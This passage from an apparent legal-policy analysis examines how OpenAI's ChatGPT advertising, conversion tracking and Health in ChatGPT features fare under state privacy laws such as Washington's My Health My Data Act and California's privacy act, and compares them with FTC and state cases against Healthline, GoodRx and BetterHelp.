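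OpenAI accepts that sending data to marketing partners meets California's definition of sharing and other states' equivalent definition of targeted advertising. It is less clear whether this is also a sale. In Virginia it is not, because OpenAI pays Meta for ads and receives no money for the data. California took a wider view in its 2022 case against the cosmetics retailer Sephora. The attorney general alleged that Sephora had sold customers' data by letting outside companies track them in return for analytics and advertising benefits, while telling customers that it did not sell data. Sephora settled for $1.2 million.

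If California applied the same reasoning to OpenAI, the sentence "We don't 'sell' Personal Data" could be false under state law. OpenAI could reply that Sephora's conduct came before California's separate rules on sharing took effect in 2023. Voters approved those rules in a 2020 ballot initiative, partly to deal with this kind of advertising, but the initiative kept "other valuable consideration" in the definition of a sale. The outcome would depend largely on whether OpenAI's contracts let its partners use the data for their own purposes. The January promise never to sell data "to advertisers" is safer for OpenAI, since most readers would understand it as a promise not to take money for their data.

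The advertiser has the first duty for conversion data because it discloses the data. If the cottages' owner is large enough for a state's act to apply, the owner must tell guests about the disclosure and let them opt out. In a data-processing addendum effective August 19, OpenAI (2026) generally treats itself and the advertiser as independent controllers, meaning that each decides how to use the data and has its own legal duties. OpenAI therefore cannot claim to be merely the advertiser's contractor, a status that would exempt many disclosures from the rules on sale and sharing.

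There are two exceptions. OpenAI acts only as a contractor when an advertiser marks a record to show that the person has opted out and the person lives in a place with a general privacy act. It also claims to be a contractor when it matches uploaded customer lists to ChatGPT accounts. The second exception may not hold in California. In a nearly identical example in the state's privacy regulations, a social media company cannot act as a clothing store's service provider when it uses the store's email list to find its customers and show them ads.

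OpenAI's own duties depend on what it does with the records. Under many state acts, processing data solely to measure an ad's performance does not count as targeted advertising. If OpenAI used the woman's booking only to add one to the cottages' total, this exclusion would probably apply. If it used the booking to predict that she would like an ad for hiking boots, it would be choosing an ad based on her activity on another company's website. These acts define that as targeted advertising, so she would have a right to opt out.

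### Opting out and the browser signal

Logged-in users can stop OpenAI from sharing their data with marketing partners through the Marketing Privacy control in their account settings. Logged-out users can do so in ChatGPT's data controls or through a link on the website, but their choice applies only to the browser they are using. OpenAI says it does not share data this way for users it knows to be under 18.

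OpenAI also accepts Global Privacy Control, a signal that some browsers and browser extensions send with every request for a web page. It lets people opt out without finding each company's settings. California and about a dozen other states require companies to treat it as a valid opt-out. The signal works only on the web, so someone who uses ChatGPT mainly through its phone app would normally still have to change the account setting.

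State laws generally allow companies to turn on such sharing by default for adults, so WIRED's finding does not by itself show a violation. A violation would be more likely if OpenAI kept sharing data after a user opted out. Testers could check part of this by comparing ChatGPT's web traffic with and without the opt-out signal, but they would miss any data OpenAI sent from its own servers.

The signal's effect on ads inside ChatGPT is also unclear. OpenAI's policy describes the opt-out in connection with promoting its own products on other sites, while separate controls cover ads for Free and Go users. Under Colorado's act, the signal must also stop any targeted advertising that uses purchases from other companies. OpenAI's public documents do not explain whether the signal or the "Personalize ads" switch prevents the use of conversion data and customer lists.

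These rights vary by state. OpenAI's *U.S. State Privacy Laws* (2026) lists 19 states with general privacy acts that require disclosures, and the August addendum adds Florida, whose act covers only a few very large companies. New York is on neither list. If OpenAI ignored a New Yorker's opt-out, the state would have to argue that the company had broken its promise to honor opt-outs.

Private plaintiffs have also sued many companies over website trackers under wiretapping laws, especially California's Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967, which allows damages of $5,000 for each violation. Such claims usually require proof that an outside company obtained the contents of a communication, although some plaintiffs argue that collecting an IP address is enough. A claim over trackers on ChatGPT's site could depend on whether a marketing partner received any chat text or a page address that reveals the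 chat's subject.

### Email addresses collected under the old policy

OpenAI collected millions of email addresses while saying it did not share personal data for advertising on other sites. If it later sent hashed versions of those addresses to Meta, that would resemble the FTC's Gateway Learning case more closely than the change to the health-topic rule does, because OpenAI's promise, like Gateway's, was about disclosing data.

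OpenAI handled the change better than Gateway in some respects. It emailed users, explained the practice in plain language and offered a way to stop it. But the April policy does not exempt information that OpenAI already had, and a user who overlooks an email has not given the consent that the Gateway settlement required for old data.

A state would still have to show that the promise mattered to consumers and, for an unfairness claim, that they suffered substantial injury. An Instagram ad for ChatGPT is a minor annoyance to most people. The deception claim would be stronger if OpenAI had begun sending identifiers before April 30, while the denial was still in force. Records of the first transmissions to each partner would show whether it had.

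### A pharmacy purchase

Conversion data can reveal an illness even if no one discloses a chat. Suppose a woman in Seattle buys a home HIV test from an online pharmacy that advertises sunscreen in ChatGPT. She uses ChatGPT's free plan and has never mentioned HIV to it. The pharmacy has put OpenAI's pixel on its order-confirmation page, and a careless employee has set it to send OpenAI the name of each product and the customer's email address.

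OpenAI receives the record and matches the email address to her ChatGPT account. The record is a strong clue about her sexual health that does not appear in any of her conversations. If the ad system uses it, she may begin to see ads for other tests or for a clinic. This would not break any of OpenAI's promises about conversations, and its classifier for sensitive chats would not detect the clue because it did not come from a chat.

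Removing the product's name would only partly help. The page address might still include it, and in a small catalog a price of $39.99 might identify the product. If the sender is a fertility clinic, even a record that reads only "appointment booked" shows that a particular person is seeking treatment.

OpenAI's Ad Tools Terms forbid advertisers to send data that could count as consumer health data under Washington's My Health My Data Act, or that could otherwise identify someone's past, present or future health status. The August addendum also bans event names and labels that imply a person's health status. The pharmacy would have broken both, and the Conversion Terms would require it to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sued over the data.

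Taken literally, the ban would prevent a specialist clinic from reporting almost any appointment. Yet OpenAI accepts hospitals and diagnostic companies as advertisers, and its October announcement promoted results from WeightWatchers, which acquired customers through ChatGPT ads at a cost 15.3% below its benchmark for paid search. A record that someone has joined a weight-loss program may itself be consumer health data. The figure came from DV Rockerbox, a measurement company that could have calculated it without sending OpenAI any customer's name, so it does not show that WeightWatchers broke the rules. But the result is a reason for the states to ask what health-related advertisers send and how OpenAI checks it.

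The contracts leave most of that checking to advertisers. OpenAI reserves the right to reject customer lists, but none of the three documents commits it to screening incoming purchase records for health information. Health companies have sent such information to other advertising platforms through tracking pixels, so a written ban may not be enough. OpenAI may have undisclosed filters. Searching its logs for terms such as "HIV", "pregnancy" and "insulin" would begin to show how well any such filters work.

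The pharmacy would be the obvious first defendant, since it disclosed the purchase. OpenAI could cite the ban as evidence that it neither wanted nor expected the record. That defense would be weaker if OpenAI's staff had seen health information arriving and let the ad system keep using it. As an independent controller, OpenAI would also need the woman's consent to process sensitive data in many of the states with general privacy acts. A pharmacy's contractual assurance that it had obtained her consent would not establish that it had done so.

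An unfairness claim would be easier to make here than for ads based on chats. OpenAI can argue that people who dislike those ads can avoid mentioning their symptoms or use a Temporary Chat. Neither would have helped the woman in Seattle, who told ChatGPT nothing and had no reason to suspect that her pharmacy was reporting her purchases to OpenAI.

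## Health information in ChatGPT and the state laws that protect it

Most people whose health information reaches OpenAI type it into ChatGPT themselves. Some also connect their medical records to ChatGPT. OpenAI has different rules for typed information and connected records, and it loosened the rules for connected records three times in 2026. HIPAA usually covers neither, so people depend mainly on state law for protection. Washington's law is the strictest.

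### How many people ask about health

In January 2026, more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide were about healthcare, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). One in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asked about healthcare each week, and over 40 million people did so every day. By July, more than 300 million people were asking each week, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Most of the increase probably comes from ChatGPT's growth, since 300 million is still a quarter of the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in October.

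These figures cover a wide range of questions, including nearly 2 million messages a week about health insurance. OpenAI has not published how many messages reveal the user's own illness or how many come from Americans on the Free and Go tiers, though it could probably work out both numbers. For the January report, it counted 33,137 health-related messages in one month from parts of Washington State more than 30 minutes from a general hospital. Although the data was anonymized, the count shows that OpenAI can sort messages by both subject and place.

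### What OpenAI keeps from ordinary chats

OpenAI keeps an ordinary chat until the user deletes it, then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. It may keep a chat longer for security or legal reasons. It also keeps any copy it already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account.

The legal exception applied in 2025, when a court order in the New York Times's copyright suit required OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. OpenAI published a notice explaining the order to users. The states' inquiry could also lead OpenAI to keep some records, because the company gives a lawful subpoena as an example of a reason to retain data.

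Unless a user opts out, OpenAI may use prompts, answers, images and files to improve its models. A limited number of employees and contractors may also read chats to investigate abuse, help users, handle legal matters or improve the models. OpenAI therefore asks people not to enter "sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used". Yet it also invites them to connect their medical records in the app's Health tab.

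To remove a diagnosis from ChatGPT, a user has to delete the chat, any memory saved from it, any file saved separately to their library, and the data OpenAI uses to choose their ads. A user who has connected medical records must disconnect those too, but according to OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*, disconnecting an app does not remove chats that have already used its data.

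### From a separate space to every conversation

On January 7, 2026, nine days before it announced ads, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space for health questions inside ChatGPT, for a limited group of users. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, users in the United States could connect their medical records through the company b.well and add Apple Health and wellness apps such as MyFitnessPal.

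OpenAI showed no ads in ChatGPT Health and did not use Health chats, files or memories for ads or to train its foundation models, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*. Health could draw on a user's other chats, but no information could pass from Health to the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI dropped the separate space on July 23 and began offering Health in ChatGPT to adults across the United States. It explained that people with access to the original version had held more than 70% of their health conversations outside it. ChatGPT could now use connected records in any conversation and draw on memories from those conversations in others. OpenAI promised that, whatever the user's training setting, it would not use the records, or conversations that used them, to train foundation models or target ads. By default, ChatGPT asked permission before using the records in an answer.

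In September OpenAI changed that default for new connections to "Allow low-risk actions", according to an autumn version of its *Health in ChatGPT*. The settings screen shows this option as giving more access than "Allow read actions", so ChatGPT can presumably now read the records without asking each time.

OpenAI made the most important change on November 19. Its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) still rules out using data that ChatGPT has synced from a connected account to train foundation models or target ads. But OpenAI may now use conversations that refer to this data, "and content derived from it", to improve models if the user's settings allow. The current version of its *Health in ChatGPT* page has the same rule. Neither page repeats the promise to keep such conversations out of ad targeting.

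| | Ordinary chats | ChatGPT Health, January | Health in ChatGPT, July | Health in ChatGPT, from November 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use in training | Yes, unless the user opts out | No | No, for records and chats that use them | Not the records; chats that refer to them, unless the user opts out |
| Use in choosing ads | Current chat; also past chats and memory if personalization is on | No | No, for records and chats that use them | Not the records; no stated rule for chats that refer to them |
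| Memories | Available across ChatGPT | Confined to Health | Available across ChatGPT | Available across ChatGPT |
| Deletion | Within 30 days of the user's request, with exceptions | User deletes chats and memories and disconnects records separately | Synced data within 30 days of disconnecting; chats remain | Same as July |

OpenAI suggests using Health to find restaurants that suit an allergy. Suppose a woman with celiac disease has connected her records and asks ChatGPT for a restaurant near her office. ChatGPT reads the diagnosis and replies that, because she has celiac disease, it has picked three places with gluten-free kitchens. In July, OpenAI promised not to use that conversation to train models or target ads, but since November it may train on it, including the sentence that names her disease.

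The diagnosis could also reach the ad system, because OpenAI may use ChatGPT's personalized replies to choose personalized ads. OpenAI would then be using a sentence that ChatGPT wrote from the synced record, while still keeping its promise about the record itself. The placement rules would stop an ad only if OpenAI counts celiac disease as a sensitive condition. OpenAI may have shortened the text without meaning to change anything about ads, and its internal drafts would show whether it intended a change.

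People who connected their records between July and November relied on the broader promise. OpenAI had told them that the training setting did not affect these conversations, so they had no reason to turn it off. The November notice does not exempt conversations from before the change. If OpenAI trains on those without asking, it will be doing something very close to what the FTC objected to in the Gateway Learning case, because the July promise was about the use of the data itself. OpenAI says only that it "may" email users about material changes. If it can prove that it emailed them and did not train on the older conversations, that would largely answer the complaint. The change came five months after the subpoena, so the states may need a further request to obtain records about it.

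### Why HIPAA usually does not apply

HIPAA applies to healthcare providers, insurers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and the contractors, called "business associates", that handle patients' information for them. OpenAI is none of these when someone asks ChatGPT about a rash.

Connecting medical records does not change this. While a blood test result is in a hospital's files, the hospital must follow HIPAA. The law also gives the patient a right to a copy, which she can have sent to an app of her choice. Under federal guidance, HIPAA no longer protects that copy once it reaches an app that is not run on the hospital's behalf, though it still protects the hospital's copy.

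The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quoted Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, who called this loss of protection dangerous. She also argued that ChatGPT is bound only by OpenAI's own disclosures and promises, but several states restrict what OpenAI may do with health data regardless of its promises, and the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule probably covers Health in ChatGPT too. The rule applies to personal health records outside HIPAA that can draw information from several sources, and requires companies to tell people about unauthorized disclosures.

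HIPAA can apply when OpenAI works for a provider or insurer. OpenAI sells them ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Clinicians, which can be used in compliance with HIPAA. It does not offer the contract HIPAA requires, a business associate agreement, for the consumer product, so a doctor who pastes a patient's notes into a personal ChatGPT account has probably broken the law. OpenAI's legal position is less clear. A company becomes a business associate through the work it does, with or without a contract, but OpenAI could argue that it didn't know it had received patient information.

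Many users do not understand which laws protect their health information. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 21 people who used chatbots for mental health support often assumed that protections such as HIPAA applied. OpenAI's help page for the original ChatGPT Health said that HIPAA did not apply to it. The current page instead uses legal terms that most patients won't understand, saying that Health is "not intended for clinical or covered-entity use" and has no business associate agreement.

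### What Washington counts as health data

Washington's My Health My Data Act covers personal information that can be linked to a person and identifies their past, present or future physical or mental health status. The definitions in Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.373.010* include symptoms, diagnoses, treatment, prescribed medication and bodily functions, and do not distinguish between serious and minor conditions.

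The definition also covers health information that a company derives from other data, including by machine learning, and to "collect" health data includes to infer, derive or "otherwise process" it. If a company uses software to infer from a woman's shopping that she is pregnant, it has collected health data about her even though she never mentioned the pregnancy.

*Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* (2025), from the Washington State Attorney General's Office, explains that a purchase of toilet paper is ordinarily not health data, but that an app that tracks digestion collects it. A purchase of nonprescription medicine counts only if the company draws a conclusion about the buyer's health from it, according to the attorney general's answer reproduced in Loeb & Loeb's *When Is Medication "Consumer Health Data" Under MHMD?* (2024). By the same reasoning, a request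 to compare the prices of two antacids is probably not health data, while a saved memory that the user has acid reflux is.

The act protects efforts to research or obtain reproductive, sexual or gender-affirming health services, so a woman who asks ChatGPT where she can get an abortion is covered even if she never says she is pregnant.

The act applies to companies of any size that do business in Washington or aim products at people there. It protects state residents and anyone whose health data a company collects in Washington. Because collecting includes processing under the act, a Texan might be able to invoke it if OpenAI processed her chats in a Washington data center.

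### Consent, sale, deletion and enforcement in Washington

A company must get a person's consent before using their health data for anything beyond the service they requested. It must first explain what data it wants, how it will use the data, who will receive it and how to withdraw consent. It needs separate consent to share the data with another company, unless the requested service depends on that sharing.

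Consent must be specific and opt-in. Accepting general terms of use or closing a pop-up does not count, and a setting that is on by default would not count either.

A sale requires a signed authorization that names the buyer, describes the data and expires after a year. The company may not refuse service to someone who declines to sign. As in California, a sale can be an exchange for something other than money.

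People can also demand deletion. The company must remove the data from its archives and, within six months, from its backups, and tell everyone who received the data to delete it. This right has fewer exceptions than deletion rights in most privacy laws, so OpenAI may be less able to keep data for legal or security reasons than its policy suggests.

Companies must also publish a health-data policy. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the attorney general's position is that this policy needs its own link and may contain nothing that the act doesn't require. OpenAI's Health Privacy Notice mentions the Washington and Nevada acts, but it covers only Health in ChatGPT and refers readers to the general privacy policy for everything else. A diagnosis typed into an ordinary chat is health data too. Unless OpenAI has another health-data policy that covers those chats, Washington could bring a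 claim over this omission without needing internal documents.

Both the attorney general and individuals can sue over violations. Individuals, unlike the attorney general, must prove injury to "business or property", which an unwelcome ad seldom causes. Private suits have been slow to appear. The first known one, filed against Amazon in February 2025, concerned location data from phone apps.

### A diagnosis, a memory and an ad

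Suppose a man in Spokane uses the free plan with memory and ad personalization switched on. He tells ChatGPT that he is always thirsty and wakes several times a night, and asks what might be wrong. ChatGPT suggests diabetes and advises a test. A week later he reports that the test was positive, and ChatGPT saves to memory that he has type 2 diabetes. The next month he asks for packed lunch ideas, and an ad for low-sugar snacks appears below the answer.

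OpenAI did not need the user's consent to receive his symptoms, because he asked what they meant and ChatGPT had to process them to answer. ChatGPT also made an inference about his health when it suggested diabetes, but he had asked for that inference.

It is less clear whether he requested the memory. He would have if he had written "remember that I have diabetes", but ChatGPT saved the fact by itself. OpenAI could argue that people who use an assistant with memory want it to remember important things, and a man with diabetes would probably be annoyed to have to repeat himself. Washington could answer that a feature he never chose is not a request. OpenAI would have a much easier argument if ChatGPT had asked him before saving the diagnosis.

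OpenAI would also need his opt-in consent to train its models on the chat, because training might improve ChatGPT's later answers but wasn't needed to give him the one he asked for. A training setting that is on by default does not meet that requirement. OpenAI's best defense would be that it removes identifying details first, because the act does not cover data that no one can reasonably link to a person. The company also promises publicly not to re-identify such data, as the act requires. But long chats are hard to anonymize, because a rare disease, an occupation and a small town may together identify someone even after software has deleted the person's name.

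If the system used the memory to choose the ad, that clearly requires consent, because ChatGPT can suggest lunches without giving an ad system the information that the man has diabetes. OpenAI might argue that the free plan needs ads because they pay for it, but users can turn personalization off without losing any features, which suggests that the service doesn't depend on personalization. If Asad Awan's assurance that OpenAI never matches ads using sensitive conversations also covers memories saved from them, the system must have used something else to choose the ad, such as the word "lunch".

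It might also have come from an unrecorded inference. Suppose the man had never mentioned diabetes but had asked for sugar-free recipes for months. The ad system could represent him with numbers close to those for diabetic products without storing the word "diabetes". A state would argue that the system had used machine learning to associate him with a condition. OpenAI would reply that it had matched a taste in food to a snack. The attorney general's answer on non-prescription medicine supports OpenAI if the system used only his food preferences, and supports the state if the system predicted a diagnosis.

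If the man clicks on the ad, the snack company may also learn something about him, because the link's tag could identify a campaign written for people managing diabetes. Washington could call that sharing health data, and perhaps selling it, since OpenAI earns money from the click. Calling it a sale is a stretch, because the advertiser is paying for a visitor. But if a court accepted that claim, OpenAI would need a signed authorization naming each advertiser, which it could hardly get during an instant auction.

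### Software that detects illness in order to withhold ads

Before any ad could appear under the man's first question, OpenAI's software had to check whether the chat concerned a sensitive health condition. That check is processing under Washington's act, because his message is health data and the act defines processing as any operation performed on such data, whatever the purpose.

OpenAI could also create a new piece of health data if it marks the conversation as "personal health" and stores that mark with the man's account. A mark that means only "no ads here" would reveal little, because OpenAI also withholds ads from conversations about grief, weapons and elections.

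It is harder to say whether this check needs his consent. On a strict reading, the check is not necessary to anything he requested, because he asked for medical information and ChatGPT could have provided it without deciding whether to show an ad. OpenAI can reply that he was using a service with ads and that keeping them away from his symptoms is part of providing it properly. The act makes allowances for work on security and fraud but none for processing that protects privacy.

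A court would probably be reluctant to rule against the check, because such a ruling would require OpenAI to get permission before keeping ads away from sick people. It would be most reluctant if the software discarded its result immediately. If OpenAI kept the results to study users or improve ad sales, its argument that the check protects users would be much weaker.

OpenAI can't rely on that argument when its check lets an ad through. It withholds ads from conversations about sensitive conditions, but Washington's act protects information about any condition, however mild. If a woman in Tacoma writes that her hay fever is dreadful and asks which trees to plant, OpenAI probably considers the conversation suitable for ads. If its system uses her message to choose one, it processes her health data for advertising. Turning personalization off would not prevent this, because OpenAI uses the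 current conversation either way. The state would need to prove only that the ad system used her message and that she had not opted in, not that OpenAI had broken a promise.

OpenAI could avoid the problem by asking Washington users for consent before it uses their chats for ads, or by choosing their ads without reading the chats. Either would cost it some revenue. It could also block ads from every conversation that mentions anyone's health, which is roughly what it told users in February it would do.

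The exception for requested services also causes difficulty when users ask about relatives, because it applies only when the request comes from the person the data is about. If a husband asks what his wife can eat during chemotherapy, the health data is hers, but she did not make the request. Read literally, the act would require her consent before ChatGPT could answer, which the legislature is very unlikely to have wanted. But requiring her consent seems reasonable for advertising, since she has even less reason than her husband to expect her cancer to influence an ad.

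### Nevada, Connecticut and California

Nevada's act took effect in March 2024 and closely follows Washington's. It also requires consent for uses beyond the requested service and written authorization for selling the data. Its definition of health data is narrower, covering only information that a company *uses to identify* someone's health status. The hay fever message might fall outside it if OpenAI's system only matched the word "trees". Only the attorney general can enforce the act.

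Connecticut's general privacy act uses a similar test, covering data that a company uses to identify a physical or mental health condition or diagnosis. Companies need consent to process this data, with exceptions such as providing a service the person specifically requested. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 added disability and treatment to the category of sensitive health data. They also require companies to state in their privacy notices whether they use personal data to train large language models. As in Nevada, individuals cannot sue.

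California's general privacy act is weaker on this point because it does not require consent first. The state's older Confidentiality of Medical Information Act may matter more. It treats some software companies as health-care providers, namely those that offer software designed to maintain medical information, either so that people can manage it or for the diagnosis or treatment of a condition.

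Health in ChatGPT seems to fit that description well. Users can browse their synced records, follow lab results over time, and keep lists of conditions and medications. Managing one's own information is enough under the California law, even though OpenAI stresses that the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. If the law applies, OpenAI generally needs a patient's authorization to use medical information for marketing or other purposes unrelated to care, and patients can sue over some violations. The argument for applying the law to ordinary chats is much weaker, because OpenAI did not design ChatGPT as a whole to maintain medical records. OpenAI's Health Privacy Notice does not mention this law.

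### New York's vetoed bill

New York nearly enacted one of the strictest health-data laws in the country, the New York Health Information Privacy Act, which its legislature passed in January 2025. The bill would have barred companies from processing health information unless the person had signed an authorization or the processing was strictly necessary for a listed purpose, such as providing a requested service. Companies would also have had to wait at least 24 hours after someone opened an account before asking for the authorization, so that people would not sign it while hurrying through registration.

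Business groups argued that the bill was too broad for companies to tell what it covered, and Governor Hochul gave similar reasons when she vetoed it in December 2025. Her veto has had little effect on the inquiry so far, because the bill would not have taken effect until a year after being signed. The veto will matter more from 2027, because New York will still have to rely on its general consumer-protection laws, while Washington need only show that a user did not consent.

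### The case for stricter limits, and the reply

Kaleva and colleagues interviewed 18 American women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, half from states that ban abortion and half from states that allow it. Many had disclosed sensitive details. Participants were often unsure or mistaken about what companies did with their data, and few did anything to protect themselves beyond saying less or deleting chats. They worried about profiling, advertising, harassment and prosecution. The sample is too small to show how common these views are, but the interviews illustrate why advocates want protection that does not depend on users finding the right setting.

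The recent history of Health in ChatGPT supports them. Someone who connected her records in July relied on a promise that OpenAI narrowed within four months. A law like Washington's gives her some protection from such changes by requiring new consent for a new use of her data.

OpenAI replies that useful health answers depend on personal information. A chatbot cannot warn about a drug interaction unless it knows which drugs a person takes. OpenAI's January report describes Rich Kaplan, a Seattle man with a rare clotting disease who used ChatGPT to find research that helped him overturn an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. ChatGPT later compared his medications with over-the-counter products he planned to take and flagged risks to his kidneys. OpenAI selected the story, but such uses are plausible, and many people have few alternatives. Seven in ten health conversations happen outside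 normal clinic hours, and Americans far from a hospital send more than 580,000 health-related messages a week.

People also seem to want the service on these terms. Most of the women in the interviews accepted the privacy risks because they found the chatbots useful, although they were more cautious about abortion. Seventy percent of health conversations took place outside the original ChatGPT Health, which suggests that users did not want to move to a separate space, though some may not have known what it offered. Strict consent rules also have a drawback, since people who are asked for consent every time they mention a headache will soon agree without reading the request.

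The reply is convincing for answers, fairly convincing for memory, and weaker for training. OpenAI says it uses these conversations to make ChatGPT a better health assistant, and better answers would benefit other patients, perhaps greatly. But OpenAI could ask for volunteers. Fewer people would take part, and they might differ from other users. That would be a real loss for research, but it doesn't justify using people's conversations without asking them.

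The reply is very weak when applied to advertising. Kaplan's drug-interaction check would have worked just as well if no ad system had seen his list of medications, and ads did not make the answers more useful to the women who gave up privacy to get them.

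## Earlier cases on health data and advertising

Regulators began bringing cases over health data and online advertising several years before ChatGPT carried ads. In most of them, a company had sent information about people's health to outside platforms such as Facebook. OpenAI says it uses conversations inside its own system and gives advertisers only totals. A state relying on the earlier cases would therefore have to show that their reasoning applies even when the data stays with one company. Nearly all the companies settled, so the cases are better evidence of what regulators will allege and companies will accept than of how courts would rule.

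### Healthline

Healthline.com publishes free health articles and earns money from ads. Dozens of trackers on the site sent advertisers and other companies the title of the article a person was reading, along with data that could uniquely identify the reader. One title was "You've Been Newly Diagnosed with MS. What's Next?" An ad company that received this title with a reader's cookie ID could infer that the reader probably had multiple sclerosis and show them ads for MS drugs on other websites, even if the reader had never mentioned the illness online.

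Healthline's consent banner had a box that readers could uncheck to turn off tracking cookies, but unchecking it did not turn them off. Healthline also kept sending data to some advertising companies after readers had used their legal right to opt out.

California sued Healthline and announced a settlement on the same day, July 1, 2025. Three of its claims concerned the banner, the failed opt-outs, and Healthline's failure to ensure its advertising contracts contained the privacy terms the law requires. The remaining claim, which has the widest implications, rested on a rule in California's privacy act that limits a company's use of personal information to purposes that fit consumers' reasonable expectations (California Attorney General, *On Data Privacy Day, Attorney General Bonta Focuses on Surveillance Pricing*, 2026). California alleged that Healthline broke this rule by sharing article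 titles that suggested a diagnosis in order to target ads. Healthline could have faced this claim even if the banner and the opt-outs had worked, because it did not depend on a broken promise.

Healthline paid $1.55 million in civil penalties, then the largest settlement under the act. The San Francisco County Superior Court's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2025) bars the company from selling or sharing personal information in a way that reveals someone is reading a "diagnosed medical condition article". Its examples include guides for people newly diagnosed with HIV, breast cancer or rheumatoid arthritis. The ban does not cover general health articles whose titles don't suggest the reader has a diagnosis. For three years, Healthline must also test its opt-outs, review which companies receive data through its trackers, and send the state confidential annual reports.

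The case is a limited precedent, because Healthline admitted nothing and the court heard no evidence. Marmor and Shively (2025) also point out in *California Attorney General Enters $1.55 Million CCPA Settlement with Healthline Media* that the complaint avoids stating whether the titles were "sensitive personal information", a category that the act protects more strongly. *California CCPA Settlement*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the case as the first in which a US regulator fined a company for disclosing inferred sensitive information instead of explicit health information. That description goes further than the state's own wording.

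ChatGPT conversations often reveal more than an article's title does. Someone who opens an article about MS may be reading it for a friend, while a user who writes "I was diagnosed with MS last week" has stated the diagnosis directly. But Healthline sent article titles to outside companies, and the University of California researchers who tested ChatGPT in a browser did not find it sending chat text to any.

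The closest equivalent to Healthline's titles is the tag that an advertiser can add to its link. If the tag belongs to a campaign for people newly diagnosed with diabetes, the advertiser could learn about as much from a click as Healthline's partners learned from a title.

OpenAI's placement rules should prevent this if OpenAI counts diabetes as a sensitive condition. They resemble California's approach, since both distinguish general health questions from signs that a particular person is ill. California's test is simpler because it depends on whether the title suggests a diagnosis, not on how sensitive the illness is. It would therefore protect the reader of a guide for people newly diagnosed with migraine, while OpenAI's rules don't make clear whether migraine counts as a sensitive condition.

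### GoodRx

GoodRx offers coupons for prescription drugs. A user enters the name of a drug and gets a coupon to show at the pharmacy. From at least October 2017 until March 2019, the company promised in its privacy policy that it never gave advertisers or any other third parties information that revealed a personal health condition.

GoodRx installed a Facebook tracking pixel in 2017, according to the US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), filed on behalf of the FTC. When a user got a coupon for Lipitor, the pixel could send Facebook the drug's name, the related condition (high cholesterol), the quantity, the pharmacy and the user's IP address. GoodRx chose labels such as "Drug Name" and "Drug Category" for these records, although a neutral label such as "Event_1" would have revealed less. In August 2019, it also compiled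 lists of people who had bought particular drugs, uploaded their email addresses and phone numbers to Facebook, and showed them health-related ads there.

In March 2019 GoodRx cut "or any other third parties" from its privacy promise, and about a month later it deleted the whole sentence without telling users. Consumer Reports revealed the data sharing in February 2020. GoodRx apologized and said it had stopped sending Facebook personal medical information, but copies of the pixel stored in several thousand users' browsers kept sending data until November.

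The complaint against GoodRx contains five counts of deception, two of unfairness, and one under the Health Breach Notification Rule. One unfairness count alleges that GoodRx used and disclosed health information for advertising without notice and consent, a claim that does not require proof that the company broke a promise. GoodRx agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for violating the notification rule, according to the FTC, and neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

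The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) permanently bars GoodRx from disclosing health information to third parties for advertising. It exempts contextual ads, which are non-personalized ads shown during a person's current visit. The exemption applies only if GoodRx does not pass the person's information to another third party, use it to build a profile, or let it affect what the person sees outside that visit. The order also lets GoodRx measure conversions.

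A ChatGPT ad that OpenAI chose from the current conversation alone would come close to meeting these conditions, but a personalized ad would not, because OpenAI would be using what someone wrote on one day to choose an ad on another. The order binds only GoodRx, but it shows what limits the FTC was willing to set for a company that knew which drugs people took.

GoodRx deleted a promise that it had been violating since at least 2017, while OpenAI left its outdated promise about health topics in its announcement and recorded the new rule in a changelog. OpenAI was more open about the change, and no public evidence suggests that its promise was false when OpenAI made it.

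The case is also relevant to the purchase records that OpenAI receives from advertisers. Facebook's rules prohibited companies from sending it health information, but Facebook concluded that GoodRx had broken them only after the Consumer Reports article prompted Facebook to investigate. OpenAI's advertising terms contain a similar ban. A state could cite Facebook's experience to argue that a ban is not enough unless the company receiving the records also checks them.

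### BetterHelp

BetterHelp matches people with therapists online. New customers fill out a questionnaire on topics such as depression, suicidal thoughts and medication. BetterHelp told people filling it out that their information would "stay private between you and your counselor". On some of its services, it also promised never to share, sell or disclose customers' email addresses to anyone.

According to the FTC, BetterHelp sent email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. For example, it gave Facebook the email addresses of BetterHelp customers and disclosed that they had been in therapy before, so that Facebook could find similar people and show them BetterHelp's ads. This helped bring in tens of thousands of paying customers and millions of dollars.

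Two of the eight counts against BetterHelp concern its own use of health information. According to the FTC's *BetterHelp, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2023), these counts allege that the company failed to disclose that it used the information to target ads and falsely claimed that it would not use it for advertising. Other counts concern disclosure to third parties. The FTC also alleged that it was unfair to collect, use and disclose health information without first getting people's affirmative express consent.

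BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million for partial refunds to customers. The FTC voted 3–0 in July 2023 to finalize the order, which lasts 20 years. It bans BetterHelp from sharing health information for advertising and from sharing any personal information for retargeting, which means showing ads to people who have already visited a company's site or app. BetterHelp also had to ask the companies that had received the data to delete it.

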